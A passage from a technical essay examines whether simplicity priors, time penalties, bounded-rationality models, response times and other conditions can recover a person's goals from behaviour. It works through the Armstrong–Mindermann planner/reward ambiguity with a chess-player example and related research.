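That evidence seems weak. If the hypothesis is true, one simple method is to search for the shortest program that produces the policy and split it into a planner and a reward function. The instructions are short, but nobody could carry them out. Even Levin's search, which looks for the program with the lowest Kt, would need about 2^1,000,000 steps for Ann. So philosophers and economists could have failed for centuries to separate goals from mistakes whether or not the method gives the right answer.

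Armstrong and Mindermann give a better argument in the final version of the paper, where they list choices that a person's behaviour may not settle. They cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. An observer can't simply adopt Ann's opinion of her own mistakes, because her opinion may depend on when and how someone asks.

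Every yes-or-no choice that Ann's policy doesn't settle could add one bit to the intended pair, but only if it matters which way the choice goes. About 400 such bits would cancel the intended pair's lead over the replay pair. If people would accept either answer as a fair account of Ann, the search can take whichever is shorter. Disagreement between cultures therefore shows only that a *particular* reasonable pair contains extra information, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann have to show that every reasonable pair does.

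The number of bits the biases can add is also limited. The final paper measures the biases by *regret*, the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the person's own. The observer knows how the environment works, so the policy and the reward function together determine the regret in every situation. The biases therefore can't add more bits than the reward function, apart from a short program that compares the two policies. (Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo makes this argument.) Ann's goal of winning takes few bits to describe, especially since her program already has to produce legal moves, but everything a person cares about would presumably take far more.

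This limits what the argument from biases can prove, but it doesn't limit the length of the intended pair, because the planner in that pair must also return a policy for every other goal Ann might have had. Still, the hypothesis looks more plausible for Ann's chess than for a whole human life. Kokotajlo is right that nobody has refuted it, but it holds only if the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains nearly everything that makes an account of that person reasonable, and he offers no evidence that it does.

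### How large is the constant?

Two pairs can be "within a constant" of each other and still differ greatly in probability, since a difference of 20 bits already means odds of a million to one. If the hypothesis is true for Ann, the intended pair leads the replay pair by 400 bits, or odds of about 10^120 to one. If the intended pair is instead 1,000 bits longer, the replay pair leads by 600 bits, or about 10^180 to one. The theorem allows both cases.

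In 2018, a reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised the problem of the constant. The submitted version used a single constant, C, as the upper limit on the number of bits each of several basic operations takes, and assumed that adding the biases to the policy takes more than 5C bits. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify, and thought Armstrong and Mindermann had chosen five to make the proof work.

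The five comes from adding two bounds: building the longest of the degenerate pairs from the policy takes up to 4C bits, and extracting the policy and the biases from the intended pair takes up to C more. If C is 200 bits per operation, the biases would have to add over 1,000 bits to Ann's policy for the assumption to hold. But the reviewer was right that the assumption gets stronger as C grows, and that C may be large because it has to cover every operation. The reviewer asked for upper bounds on C.

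Another theorem in the submission had the same weakness. It placed the degenerate pairs among the simplest half, quarter or smaller fraction of a set of compatible pairs, but only if the set was large enough. The required size grew by a factor of 16 for each bit added to C. For Ann, the set would need more than 2^1,000,800 members for the theorem to apply.

The authors' response explained why the biases are complex. The reviewer found this convincing and raised the paper's score, but also recommended putting more emphasis on the results about simplicity and less on the worst-case regret theorem, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

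The final version credits that theorem to Everitt and colleagues and drops the assumption about 5C. Armstrong and Mindermann now call a programming language *c-reasonable* if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate one, or reversing its signs, adds at most c bits. They prove that the degenerate pairs in such a language are within c bits of the minimum, and conjecture, with informal arguments, that the intended pair is longer. They still give no figure for c, and count a language as reasonable if they feel that its c is "intuitively low enough".

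John Tromp's binary lambda calculus is a tiny programming language in which every program is a function. Applying the intended planner to the intended reward function takes two bits and gives the policy. Turning the policy into a planner that ignores its input takes two more bits, and a reward function that returns zero for every action in every situation takes about 10. In this language, the replay pair is therefore at most about 14 bits longer than the intended pair, whoever the person is. This calculation is not from any of the papers.

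Fourteen bits is about as low as anyone could hope for, but it still corresponds to odds of about 16,000 to one. A figure this low also makes the hypothesis more fragile, because 14 unsettled choices would cancel the intended pair's lead.

The choice of language can change which pair wins. Suppose the intended pair is 1,000,800 bits long in an ordinary language, 600 more than the replay pair. Another language has a built-in library of human psychology that shortens the intended pair by 5,000 bits, to 995,800. The replay pair can use the library too, by running the whole intended pair inside its planner, but it is then 996,200 bits long, 400 more than the intended pair. It isn't obvious that either language is unreasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

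Even if the library saved a million bits, the intended pair's lead would still be 400 bits, because anything that shortens the intended pair also shortens the replay pair. A language can give the intended pair a much larger lead only if connecting two programs or ignoring an input takes many bits. There is no such limit on how far the intended pair can fall behind.

### Competitors of about the same length

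Even if the intended pair beats the replay pair, the sign-flipped pair may be just as short as the intended one. If their lengths differed by one bit, the odds between Ann wanting to win and Ann wanting to lose would be two to one.

Kokotajlo thought that this proved too much, because in any field one can reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel. If this defeated Occam's razor for preferences, it would defeat the razor everywhere. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so the study of preferences must be different. The difference seems to be in how people use the theory. Someone with a doubly reversed theory of physics makes the same predictions as everyone else, while an AI that maximises a reversed reward function works against the person it is supposed to help.

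A commenter in the thread objected more generally that many ways of dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function are about as complex as the correct one. If there are N of them, the correct one has only about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest, unless simplicity and correctness are specially connected. Kokotajlo answered that theories of similar complexity can still differ in complexity, so if one theory is made by adding a twist to another, a search for the simplest theory finds the original first.

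This works for pairs that someone builds out of the intended one, but not for independent competitors. Ann's attachment to her queen, for example, can be explained as a mistake or as a goal. Both accounts need a number for how much the queen counts, and they differ only in whether that number goes in the planner or the reward function. Neither account is built out of the other, so which one is a few bits shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with Ann.

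Kokotajlo gave an example in which he found it natural to trust the simpler explanation. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little money, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. Each of these could be a separate failure to act on a real concern, or the person might mainly want to appear caring. The second explanation is much simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason, which shows that people sometimes use something like Occam's razor to judge each other's motives. But the simpler explanation here is also psychologically familiar, and nobody is tempted by the still simpler idea that the person wants nothing.

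Armstrong was less worried about the three standard degenerate pairs than about others almost as bad. He wrote that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three, but that the others would fit the new requirement. Excluding all of those too, he argued, would more or less mean specifying the intended pair by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if his hypothesis is true, nobody needs to exclude any pair longer than the intended one.

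### Laws of physics and reward functions

Much of the thread discussed an analogy with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws applied to initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a law that the recorded events happen, or they could be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Kokotajlo argued that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning worked, Occam's razor could not find the laws of physics either.

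Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy and needs no second step. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is that the recorded events happen, posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. The analogy is fair up to this point, but another commenter noticed that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on one state after another, while a person's policy shows their planner acting on a single reward function. Even an observer who knows Ann's whole policy never sees what her planner would do with another goal.

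The commenter who raised the 1 in N objection thought that the razor might find useful laws in physics, because physics follows simple rules whatever the starting state. But the commenter "would be astonished" if humans had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour, and didn't trust the speed prior much more than Solomonoff's. This doubt is more fundamental than the dispute about bits. A penalty on computing time favours programs that run quickly. If the brain doesn't work by applying a planner to a reward function, its limited speed is no reason to expect that the favoured program will.

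Kokotajlo similarly suspected that better theories of the brain would explain behaviour in terms of many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and he thought these arguments might depend on philosophical questions about what rationality is.

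## Do models of people with limited thinking time recover their goals?

So far, Ann's limited thinking time has only been a reason to prefer explanations that are quick to compute. Psychologists instead start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort, and ask how Ann would play if she used both sensibly. This approach does not penalise slow explanations, but it explains some of Ann's apparent mistakes as reasonable ways to save time and effort, which could make her goals easier to identify.

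(The figures for Ann in this section, and the other worked examples, are calculations made for illustration and don't come from the papers.)

### The price of thinking

*Resource rationality* is the idea that people choose well given what it costs them to think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one, among all those a person's brain can run, with the highest value of

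E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)].

Here u(result) is how good the resulting decision is for the person, t is how long the heuristic runs, and ρ is the mental resources it ties up. λ is how much those resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else. In 2014, Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh proposed a version of this principle called computational rationality.

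Suppose giving up the queen is the right move in one out of 200 positions where Ann could do it, and then raises her chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Checking uses a minute of her clock time, which lowers her chance of winning by one point. Checking every time would gain her 0.25 points on average and lose her one, so she does better to keep the queen without checking. In a game played by post, where a minute makes almost no difference to her chance of winning, she should check.

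Some well-known biases may result from saving thinking time in this way. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) explained why people overestimate the chance of a shark attack. Someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes might miss the one that matters. If they imagine five rounds of Russian roulette at the true odds, there is a 40% chance that the gun fires in none of them. It is better to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much is at stake. This makes disasters seem too likely, but it leads to more reliable decisions when people can imagine only a few outcomes.

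Griffiths also argued that an AI would need a model of this kind to work out what people want. It should not conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they do not want to cure it.

Armstrong and Mindermann accepted that this approach could in theory redefine many biases as optimal uses of limited computation, and so provide a prior over human planners. But they thought it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

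The objection about evolution has some force. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the formula already, so people don't solve it in their heads. But evolution did not select heuristics to serve what people now care about. After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them. Griffiths replied that he wasn't claiming to explain all suboptimal behaviour this way. An AI that assumed this habit was well adapted might conclude that people want to store fat. The objection is weaker for habits that people learn in pursuit of their own goals, as Ann presumably learned hers.

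A more basic difficulty is that the method starts by assuming the goal. Researchers state what problem the mind is solving, list the available algorithms and the computing resources each one needs, derive the best trade-off, and compare it with what people do. If the prediction is wrong, Lieder and Griffiths allow them to revise either the problem or the resource requirements. For instance, people in perceptual experiments gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their earnings. They may use their time badly, or they may care about being right as well as about the money. This is the original ambiguity between planner and reward function. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

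### Goals behind failed plans

Some researchers have nevertheless used limited planners to infer goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then searches again. The agent draws a random search budget each time. The observer tracks many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match the agent's movements.

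One task is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem but uses its only key on the nearest door and then can't reach the gem. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that looked only a few steps ahead would have made this mistake. In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals in ten such examples. The observer's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes the agent knows the best plan but acts with random noise.

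The table gives how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's route.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Noisy actions | Noisy actions, with routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

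The standard method does badly in the larger tasks mainly because it runs out of time computing good actions for an enormous number of states. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused it on the states along the agent's actual route, it was more accurate than their own method in all four tasks. So at this stage of the route, modelling limited search helped mainly by reducing the observer's computation.

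The results also depend on having roughly the right planner. The suboptimal agents in the table used the same planning model as the observer. When the agents used a cruder rule of thumb to guide their search in the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. With routes from five real people, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% in the block task. Both figures are well above chance, but the people had only three or five goals to choose from.

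### Inferring how long someone thinks

An observer may not know how much an agent thinks. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred this along with the agent's goal. In their example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to work out. No assignment of rewards to the two stars makes all of this behaviour optimal, but an agent that prefers orange and can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

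If R is the reward function and β is the number of steps the agent searches, their model gives an action a in situation s the probability

sum over β of P(β) × P(a | s, R, β).

The observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. A single long search also provides the answers for all the shorter budgets, because the search algorithms can stop at any point and give an approximate answer.

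In a simulated maze with five exits, the method had to infer how much each exit was worth to an agent. It predicted 44% of the agent's moves correctly, compared with 20% for a model with random noise. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards. The budgets were thus easier to recover than the goals, even though the agents were simulated and the observer knew their planning method.

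They also studied people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, modelling the budget hardly changed prediction accuracy. But the inferred budgets made sense. The weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the description. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best earlier approach and 42.1% for a network that imitated human moves without searching. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

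The chess result is the closest to Ann's case, but we can learn little from it about inferring goals. The researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, and they trained a network on about six million moves to evaluate positions before fitting the budgets. If a player had been reluctant to lose her queen, their results would have shown her searching slightly less or slightly more.

More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used human data to infer both people's reward and how far ahead they plan. The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the point that inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the person plans. It assumes that people pursue one reward throughout but look further ahead in some situations than in others. Fifty-two people crossed a simulated road on foot, and 47 overtook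 cars on a simulated motorway. For each task, the researchers trained four planners that shared a reward function but looked different distances ahead, then learned how to mix them in each situation.

On new episodes, this predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for the standard version of the method. However, a network that copied people's actions, with no reward function, predicted 69% and 79%. Judged by prediction alone, this network would be the best of the three, although it is in effect a replay planner.

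Kim and colleagues also checked whether the new planners changed the inferred reward. The correlation between the new rewards and those from the standard method was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This suggests the method is fairly stable, but the two methods could both be wrong. For outside evidence, they turned to questionnaires and found that planning depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians, with a correlation of −0.30. This shrank to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for people's scores in the task. In any case, this evidence is about the planner, and the study has no comparable test of whether the inferred reward is what people wanted.

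Computing time is not the only limit one can model in this way. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, models agents with limited memory.

### What the time of a choice reveals

All these methods infer how much someone thinks from what they do, but one could also measure how long they take. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) proved in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal preferences that choices alone do not determine.

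When people choose differently on different occasions, the option they choose most often isn't necessarily the one they prefer on average. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 60% of the time. Perhaps tea is better for them by one unit on those days, and coffee is better by three units on the other 40%. Coffee is then better for them by 0.6 units on average.

The extra assumption is that people decide faster when the difference in utility between the options is larger. In their 2018 working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite many experiments that support this, with questions ranging from which of two numbers is larger to which of two colours someone likes better. If the assumption holds, the person in the example will choose coffee quickly and tea slowly. If they choose coffee slowly instead, the example can't be right.

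Let p be the share of occasions on which the person chooses tea, and let F_tea(t) and F_coffee(t) be the shares of tea and coffee choices made within time t. The person likes tea at least as much as coffee, on average, if

F_coffee(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_tea(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition is equivalent to the person having chosen tea at least as often as coffee by every deadline. Let D be the amount by which tea is better on a given occasion, which is negative when coffee is better. The choices made by a given deadline are those where tea and coffee differ by at least some amount v. So the condition means that P(D ≥ v) is at least P(D ≤ −v) for every v. The average of D is the integral of P(D ≥ v) − P(D ≤ −v) over v, so it can't be negative, which means that tea is at least as good as coffee on average.

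The theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, nor about exactly how much faster people decide as the difference grows. With the further assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal preferences between options that nobody has seen the person compare. If they choose juice over tea slowly and juice over coffee quickly, juice is only slightly better than tea and much better than coffee, so they prefer tea to coffee. (For "slowly" and "quickly", one has to compare particular percentiles of the response times, which depend on how often the person chooses juice.)

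Machine-learning researchers have begun to use this to train language models, which often learn from people's choices between two answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response times to the usual choice data, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a sign of how strong a preference is. Much of this work relies on the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries at +½ and −½ and lets the evidence drift at a rate equal to the difference in reward. The average end point is then the drift multiplied by the average time, which gives

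difference in reward = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / (2 × average time).

The same paper proves that a model cannot adapt correctly to every new type of person from choices alone, but can if response times follow this pattern. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree.

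The link between time and strength of preference is plausible for drinks, but less so for chess. Ann might need ten minutes to see that giving up her queen wins by force. The move is far better than any other, but she is slow because the winning line is long. An observer who applied the formula would conclude that she hardly cared which move she played. An observer who used a model of limited search would instead infer that she was searching deeply.

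### Which planners the observer allows

All these methods get further than a bare charge for time because they consider only planners that pursue the reward function. The clearest example is the model with random noise, which appears in most of these studies as a baseline:

P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × R(s, a)).

In this formula, β measures how reliably the person takes better actions. Reversing the signs of both β and R leaves every probability unchanged, so the formula has its own sign-flipped pair. Researchers rule out the flipped version by requiring that β not be negative. If β is zero, the planner's choices don't depend on the reward function, but they are random and can't reproduce Ann's moves. No value of β produces the replay planner.

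The search models exclude the same planners. In the maze with the gems, a smaller search budget or more randomness makes the agent worse at reaching its gem, but no setting makes it plan to avoid the gem. *Time Will Tell* assumes that people take whichever option is better for them at that moment. People with the opposite preferences who always took the worse option, and decided faster when the difference was larger, would produce the same choices and response times, so every preference inferred from their data would be backwards.

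Rohin Shah told Filan on the podcast AXRP that he had trained one neural network to act as the planner while learning the reward function alongside it. He required only that the two together match simulated human behaviour. They did, but an agent that optimised the learned reward earned about zero on average, which is what Shah would expect from a random reward function.

Limiting the planners doesn't remove every degenerate pair. The behaviour-encoding reward explains the behaviour with any planner that pursues rewards, however far ahead it looks. The studies avoid this reward mostly by limiting the reward functions too, so that the observer only chooses among three gems or estimates the values of five exits. Kim and colleagues let a neural network score any action in any situation, so their reward could have encoded people's behaviour, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In all ten kinds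 of road situation they compared, the reward favoured moving up the screen over doing nothing, although in six of them the participants more often did nothing.

A penalty on time can be useful once the set of possible planners is restricted. Under their usual settings, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the search budget from a distribution with an average of 38 steps. For long searches, each extra step makes a budget about 5% less probable, a penalty of about 0.07 bits. Like KT, this penalizes time itself, but at a lower rate. Here it helps the observer decide whether an agent wanted the blue gem and planned badly or wanted another gem and planned at length. Under KT, the same kind of penalty favours the replay planner, because nothing excludes that planner from the comparison.

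The same assumptions would help explain why Ann keeps her queen. If she keeps it to save thinking, she should give it up more often when she has plenty of time, whereas if she simply likes having a queen, the clock should make little difference. But the comparison only works if the observer assumes that her goals don't change with the clock. Otherwise one could say that she loves her queen more in fast games than in slow ones. And if she keeps it in slow games too, she may only be following a habit she learned in fast ones.

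### Replaying the clock

It might seem that response times could rule out the replay planner even without such assumptions, since a planner that only repeats Ann's moves has no reason to hesitate where she does. But it can repeat the hesitation as well. (This argument is not from any of the papers.)

Suppose the observer records how long Ann takes over each move and requires an explanation to produce both the moves and the times. If the shortest program that does this is 1,050,000 bits long, a replay planner can consist of that program and a 200-bit wrapper, which makes 1,050,200 bits. As before, the intended pair can be at most about 400 bits shorter than the shortest replay explanation, because a replay planner can run the intended pair and pass on each move as soon as it appears.

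A stricter observer could require the planner's own computation to take as long as Ann does, instead of letting the planner print a number of seconds. A replay planner that runs the intended pair would meet this requirement automatically, and a replay planner that finishes early could count until the time is up. Counting would increase its KT, but the intended pair has to run for just as long.

The degenerate explanation still works when choices are random. For the person choosing between tea and coffee, a replay planner can store a drift rate for each pair of drinks and simulate the build-up of evidence, which will produce the right choices with the right spread of response times. In the intended account, the drift rates are differences in reward, but the replay planner stores them as facts about how the person behaves, and the reward function paired with it is still zero.

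## What would have to be added to a time penalty?

Time penalties leave four degenerate accounts of Ann in the running: the replay pair, the greedy pair, the reversed greedy pair, and the sign-flipped pair in which she wants to lose. Researchers and forum commenters have proposed several other conditions that an explanation should meet. (The tests on Ann's pairs and the figures for her are worked out for this example and don't come from the works discussed.)

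### Doing better than chance

The commenter who wanted the policy to be quick to compute also required the planner to be much better than chance at achieving its reward function. Over a 40-move game, Ann collects 40 points from the behaviour-encoding reward, while someone choosing at random among 35 moves each turn collects about 1.1, so the greedy pair passes easily. With the signs reversed, Ann gets −40 and the random player about −1.1, so the reversed greedy pair fails. The sign-flipped pair also fails if Ann wins more often than a random player would.

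Whether the replay pair passes depends on how one measures success. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, is zero for both the replay pair and the greedy pair. A rule that favours low regret would therefore rank both above the intended pair, in which Ann makes mistakes. Comparing Ann with chance works better, because under a zero reward function every policy scores the same, so she does no better than chance.

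But this condition hardly constrains the planner. Every compatible pair produces the same policy, so whether Ann does well at a reward function depends only on her policy and that function. The replay planner can still be paired with any reward function at which she beats chance, and the shortest such function gives the shortest replay pair. For Ann, that function might reward keeping the queen. The commenter expected better results from requiring both a simple reward function and an effective planner, but added that this tends to select simple instrumental goals, such as maximising entropy.

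Someone replying in the same thread warned that assumptions of this kind will inevitably be wrong somewhere. Suppose that, for reasons nobody yet understands, human actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people are better than random at getting what they want might then infer that people want that future. Another participant thought people were already taking such actions by trying to build AI that could turn out unfriendly. The danger is small in Ann's case because anyone can count her wins.

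One could also require the planner to do well on other goals. The replay planner then fails, because it still plays to win when its reward function favours losing. The greedy planner fails on goals that require looking ahead. But any competent planner will play Ann's moves if given the behaviour-encoding reward, so this test doesn't rule out that reward when it is paired with a better planner. A time penalty would help a little by counting against perfect planners, which otherwise do best on this test.

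### Simple goals that are hard to serve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she looks for goals that are much simpler than any policy that serves them equally well. For a policy π and a utility function U, which scores whole histories instead of single actions, one finds the shortest program for any policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U. One then subtracts the length of U. The best candidates for what the agent wants are the utility functions with the highest value of

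min K(π′) − K(U),

where K is description length. How well a policy does is its expected utility over the environments in Solomonoff's prior.

The behaviour-encoding reward gains nothing under this measure. Only Ann's policy earns the maximum reward from it, so the first term is 1,000,000 bits, but the function contains her policy and is 1,000,200 bits long, which leaves −200. The zero reward function comes out at about zero, because even the simplest policy does as well on it as Ann does. Ann does as badly as possible on the reversed behaviour-encoding reward, and very badly on the goal of losing. A program that always plays the first legal move does at least as well as she does on either, so both come out negative. The replay planner cannot raise any of these values, because the formula doesn't include a planner.

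The score for the goal of winning depends on how heavily computing time is penalised. Suppose a program that recognises a win takes 2,000 bits, and another 200 bits turn it into a search of the whole game, which plays at least as well as Ann. If only length counts, winning then scores at most 200 bits, and the same limit applies to any other goal that a search can pursue. Under Kt, value iteration adds 160 bits for its running time, which raises the limit to about 350. Under KT, the time penalty on the search is too large for the search to limit the score. If no program with a lower KT than Ann's plays as well as she does, winning scores about 1,997,000 bits. A heavy time penalty helps the intended goal here because it adds many bits to the alternative policies.

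Kosoy's definition avoids this limit without penalizing time, because no program can find the best policy under Solomonoff's prior. But a commenter pointed out that short programs can approximate that policy very closely if they are allowed to run for an extremely long time, so some highly capable agents might still score low. Kosoy agreed, and said she expects the version that doesn't penalize computation to be only a toy model.

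In a variant of the measure, one picks policies at random instead of looking for the shortest program. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI that learns its users' values, makes the probability of a goal proportional to

2^−K(U) / P(a random policy serves U at least as well).

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* measures an agent's intelligence as minus the logarithm of a probability like the one in the denominator. The result depends on how the random policy is chosen. A commenter noticed that if every action is equally likely, the goal of behaving exactly as the agent does could be chosen as the best explanation. For Ann, a random policy would have to match her move in all 4.8 × 10^44 positions, so this goal would give her about 2.5 × 10^45 bits of intelligence, yet it takes only a million bits to describe. If short programs are more likely than long ones to generate the random policy,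 Ann's policy has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, and the goal loses this advantage.

Simple goals that resemble the right one are harder to exclude. Another commenter compared happiness measured by certain chemical states in the brain with happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which would not include keeping brains in vats. Ordinary human behaviour might serve both goals about equally well, and the chemical version would then be preferred because it is simpler. The measure excludes goals that are easy to serve more readily. Ann keeps her queen, but a short program could probably do this just as reliably, so the goal of keeping the queen scores low.

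Kosoy also expects that one can infer a utility function more or less exactly only for a perfect agent, who doesn't need an AI to plan better. For an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. Even a perfect agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its utility function. Kosoy had conjectured that two utility functions with the same optimal policy must be equivalent, up to rescaling, in the neighbourhood of each possible history. She marked the conjecture as false after a reader asked about changes to the utility of outcomes that the agent never lets happen.

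*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a measure based on prediction. In its example, a mouse moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. The researcher picks a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, works out how the mouse would move if it were optimising for that target, and measures how well this predicts its actual movements. A utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese cannot encode the movements themselves, so choosing this target excludes the behaviour-encoding reward. But one of the method's developers, writing from memory on a forum, thought that a policy that does worse than random behaviour scores higher the worse it does. If so, a mouse that always avoids the cheese would also score well, and researchers would still need a rule to distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

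### One planner for many tasks

Rohin Shah suggested a different test in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post. He argued that people recognise a bias as a bias partly because it shows up in many situations where they want very different things. Suppose an observer watches someone in several tasks and infers a single planner for all of them, with a separate reward function for each. By Shah's test, one planner is better than another if the reward function inferred with it for a new task is likely to be simpler.

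Suppose Ann plays 20 kinds of game. In some she wants to win, in others to draw with a child or lose as fast as possible. If her planner takes a million bits to describe and each goal takes 2,000, the intended account takes 1,040,000 bits. The greedy planner is short, but every game needs its own reward that encodes her behaviour and contains a copy of her thinking, so that account takes about 20 million bits. The reversed greedy pair is no shorter.

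However, this comparison only works if each reward function must be a separate program. If one program is allowed to produce all 20, it can store Ann's thinking once, and the greedy account is again only a few hundred bits longer than the intended one. Shah said that the correct planner has much more explanatory power, and that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't really capture this.

If the observer holds back one of the 20 games, a replay planner that has memorised the other 19 also fails, because it cannot play the twentieth. But an observer who already knows Ann's whole policy can put all 20 games into the replay planner from the start. A more sophisticated replay planner could also handle new games by reading what each one requires and playing for that, with a reward function of zero throughout. The test is therefore weaker when Ann's goal can be inferred from the situation itself.

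The sign-flipped planner passes, because it works in every game once the reward functions are reversed. Shah thought only the intended pair and its sign-flip would pass, and proposed breaking the tie by assuming people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. He was less confident about an observer who has the policy for a person's whole life and wants to infer all their values at once. In that case, one could assume that people plan hierarchically, which might bring back separate tasks, or that they are optimal given their limited resources. He said both answers felt like hacks.

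A time penalty still has some use in this test. A perfect planner could also explain Ann's 20 games fairly simply if each reward function included her fondness for her queen. The penalty would count against this explanation because the planner would have to search for the best moves under each new goal.

### Looking at how the person decides

None of these conditions requires an observer to know how Ann arrives at her moves. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this matters. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call his bet or fold; either choice ends the hand. She has a full house, three kings and two tens, and the only hand that beats it is four tens. Bob is unlikely to hold both of the missing tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. The reward functions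 for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call here, but the first seems to describe someone who wants money, while the second describes someone who believes Bob has the tens and wants him to win.

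This reading relies on the names of the variables. Suppose we rename the estimate in the second program as the chance of losing (the renaming is not in the paper). The code still does the same thing, but now it describes an Alice who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this difficulty to *symbol grounding*, the problem of what gives the symbols inside a system their meaning. With people, we would first have to find out what the symbols in a brain are.

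Experiments could help. *Agency from a causal perspective* describes a Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. If someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he might water it less. When a decision adapts like this to a change in something else, that thing may be part of what the decision is optimising. Such an experiment could show that Alice's decision responds to the size of the pot. To conclude that she wants to win the pot rather than give it away, one would also have to assume that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

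Looking inside Ann's head would probably exclude the greedy pair and its reversal, since her brain presumably doesn't choose a move and then score all 35 to see which one it chose. But it might support the replay pair. Ann plays by habit, so nothing in her brain during a game has to correspond to wanting to win. In the intended account, the goal of winning shaped her habits during practice, so the observer would have to study how she learned. Even then, a defender of the sign-flipped account could say that the signal her brain produces after a win is a penalty that she mistakenly seeks out.

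This evidence would make a time penalty almost redundant. The penalty was used because Ann's brain can do only a limited amount of computing, and an observer who can see the computation can measure it directly.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could tell what Alice wants by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards. But they add that people who judge each other this way already rely on many *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Behaviour can't confirm or refute these assumptions, so Armstrong regards them as part of the definition of what a person wants.

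One of his examples uses regret in the everyday sense. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If we assume that expressions of regret show what people want, this person prefers the sword. Strictly, they could still be anti-rational, if they want the sword, also want to lie about it, and fail completely at lying. Repeated trials make this less plausible. If the person also keeps acting to get the sword, the remaining alternative is a planner that is rational about obtaining things but anti-rational about discussing them. That planner is more complex, so a preference for simplicity begins to help.

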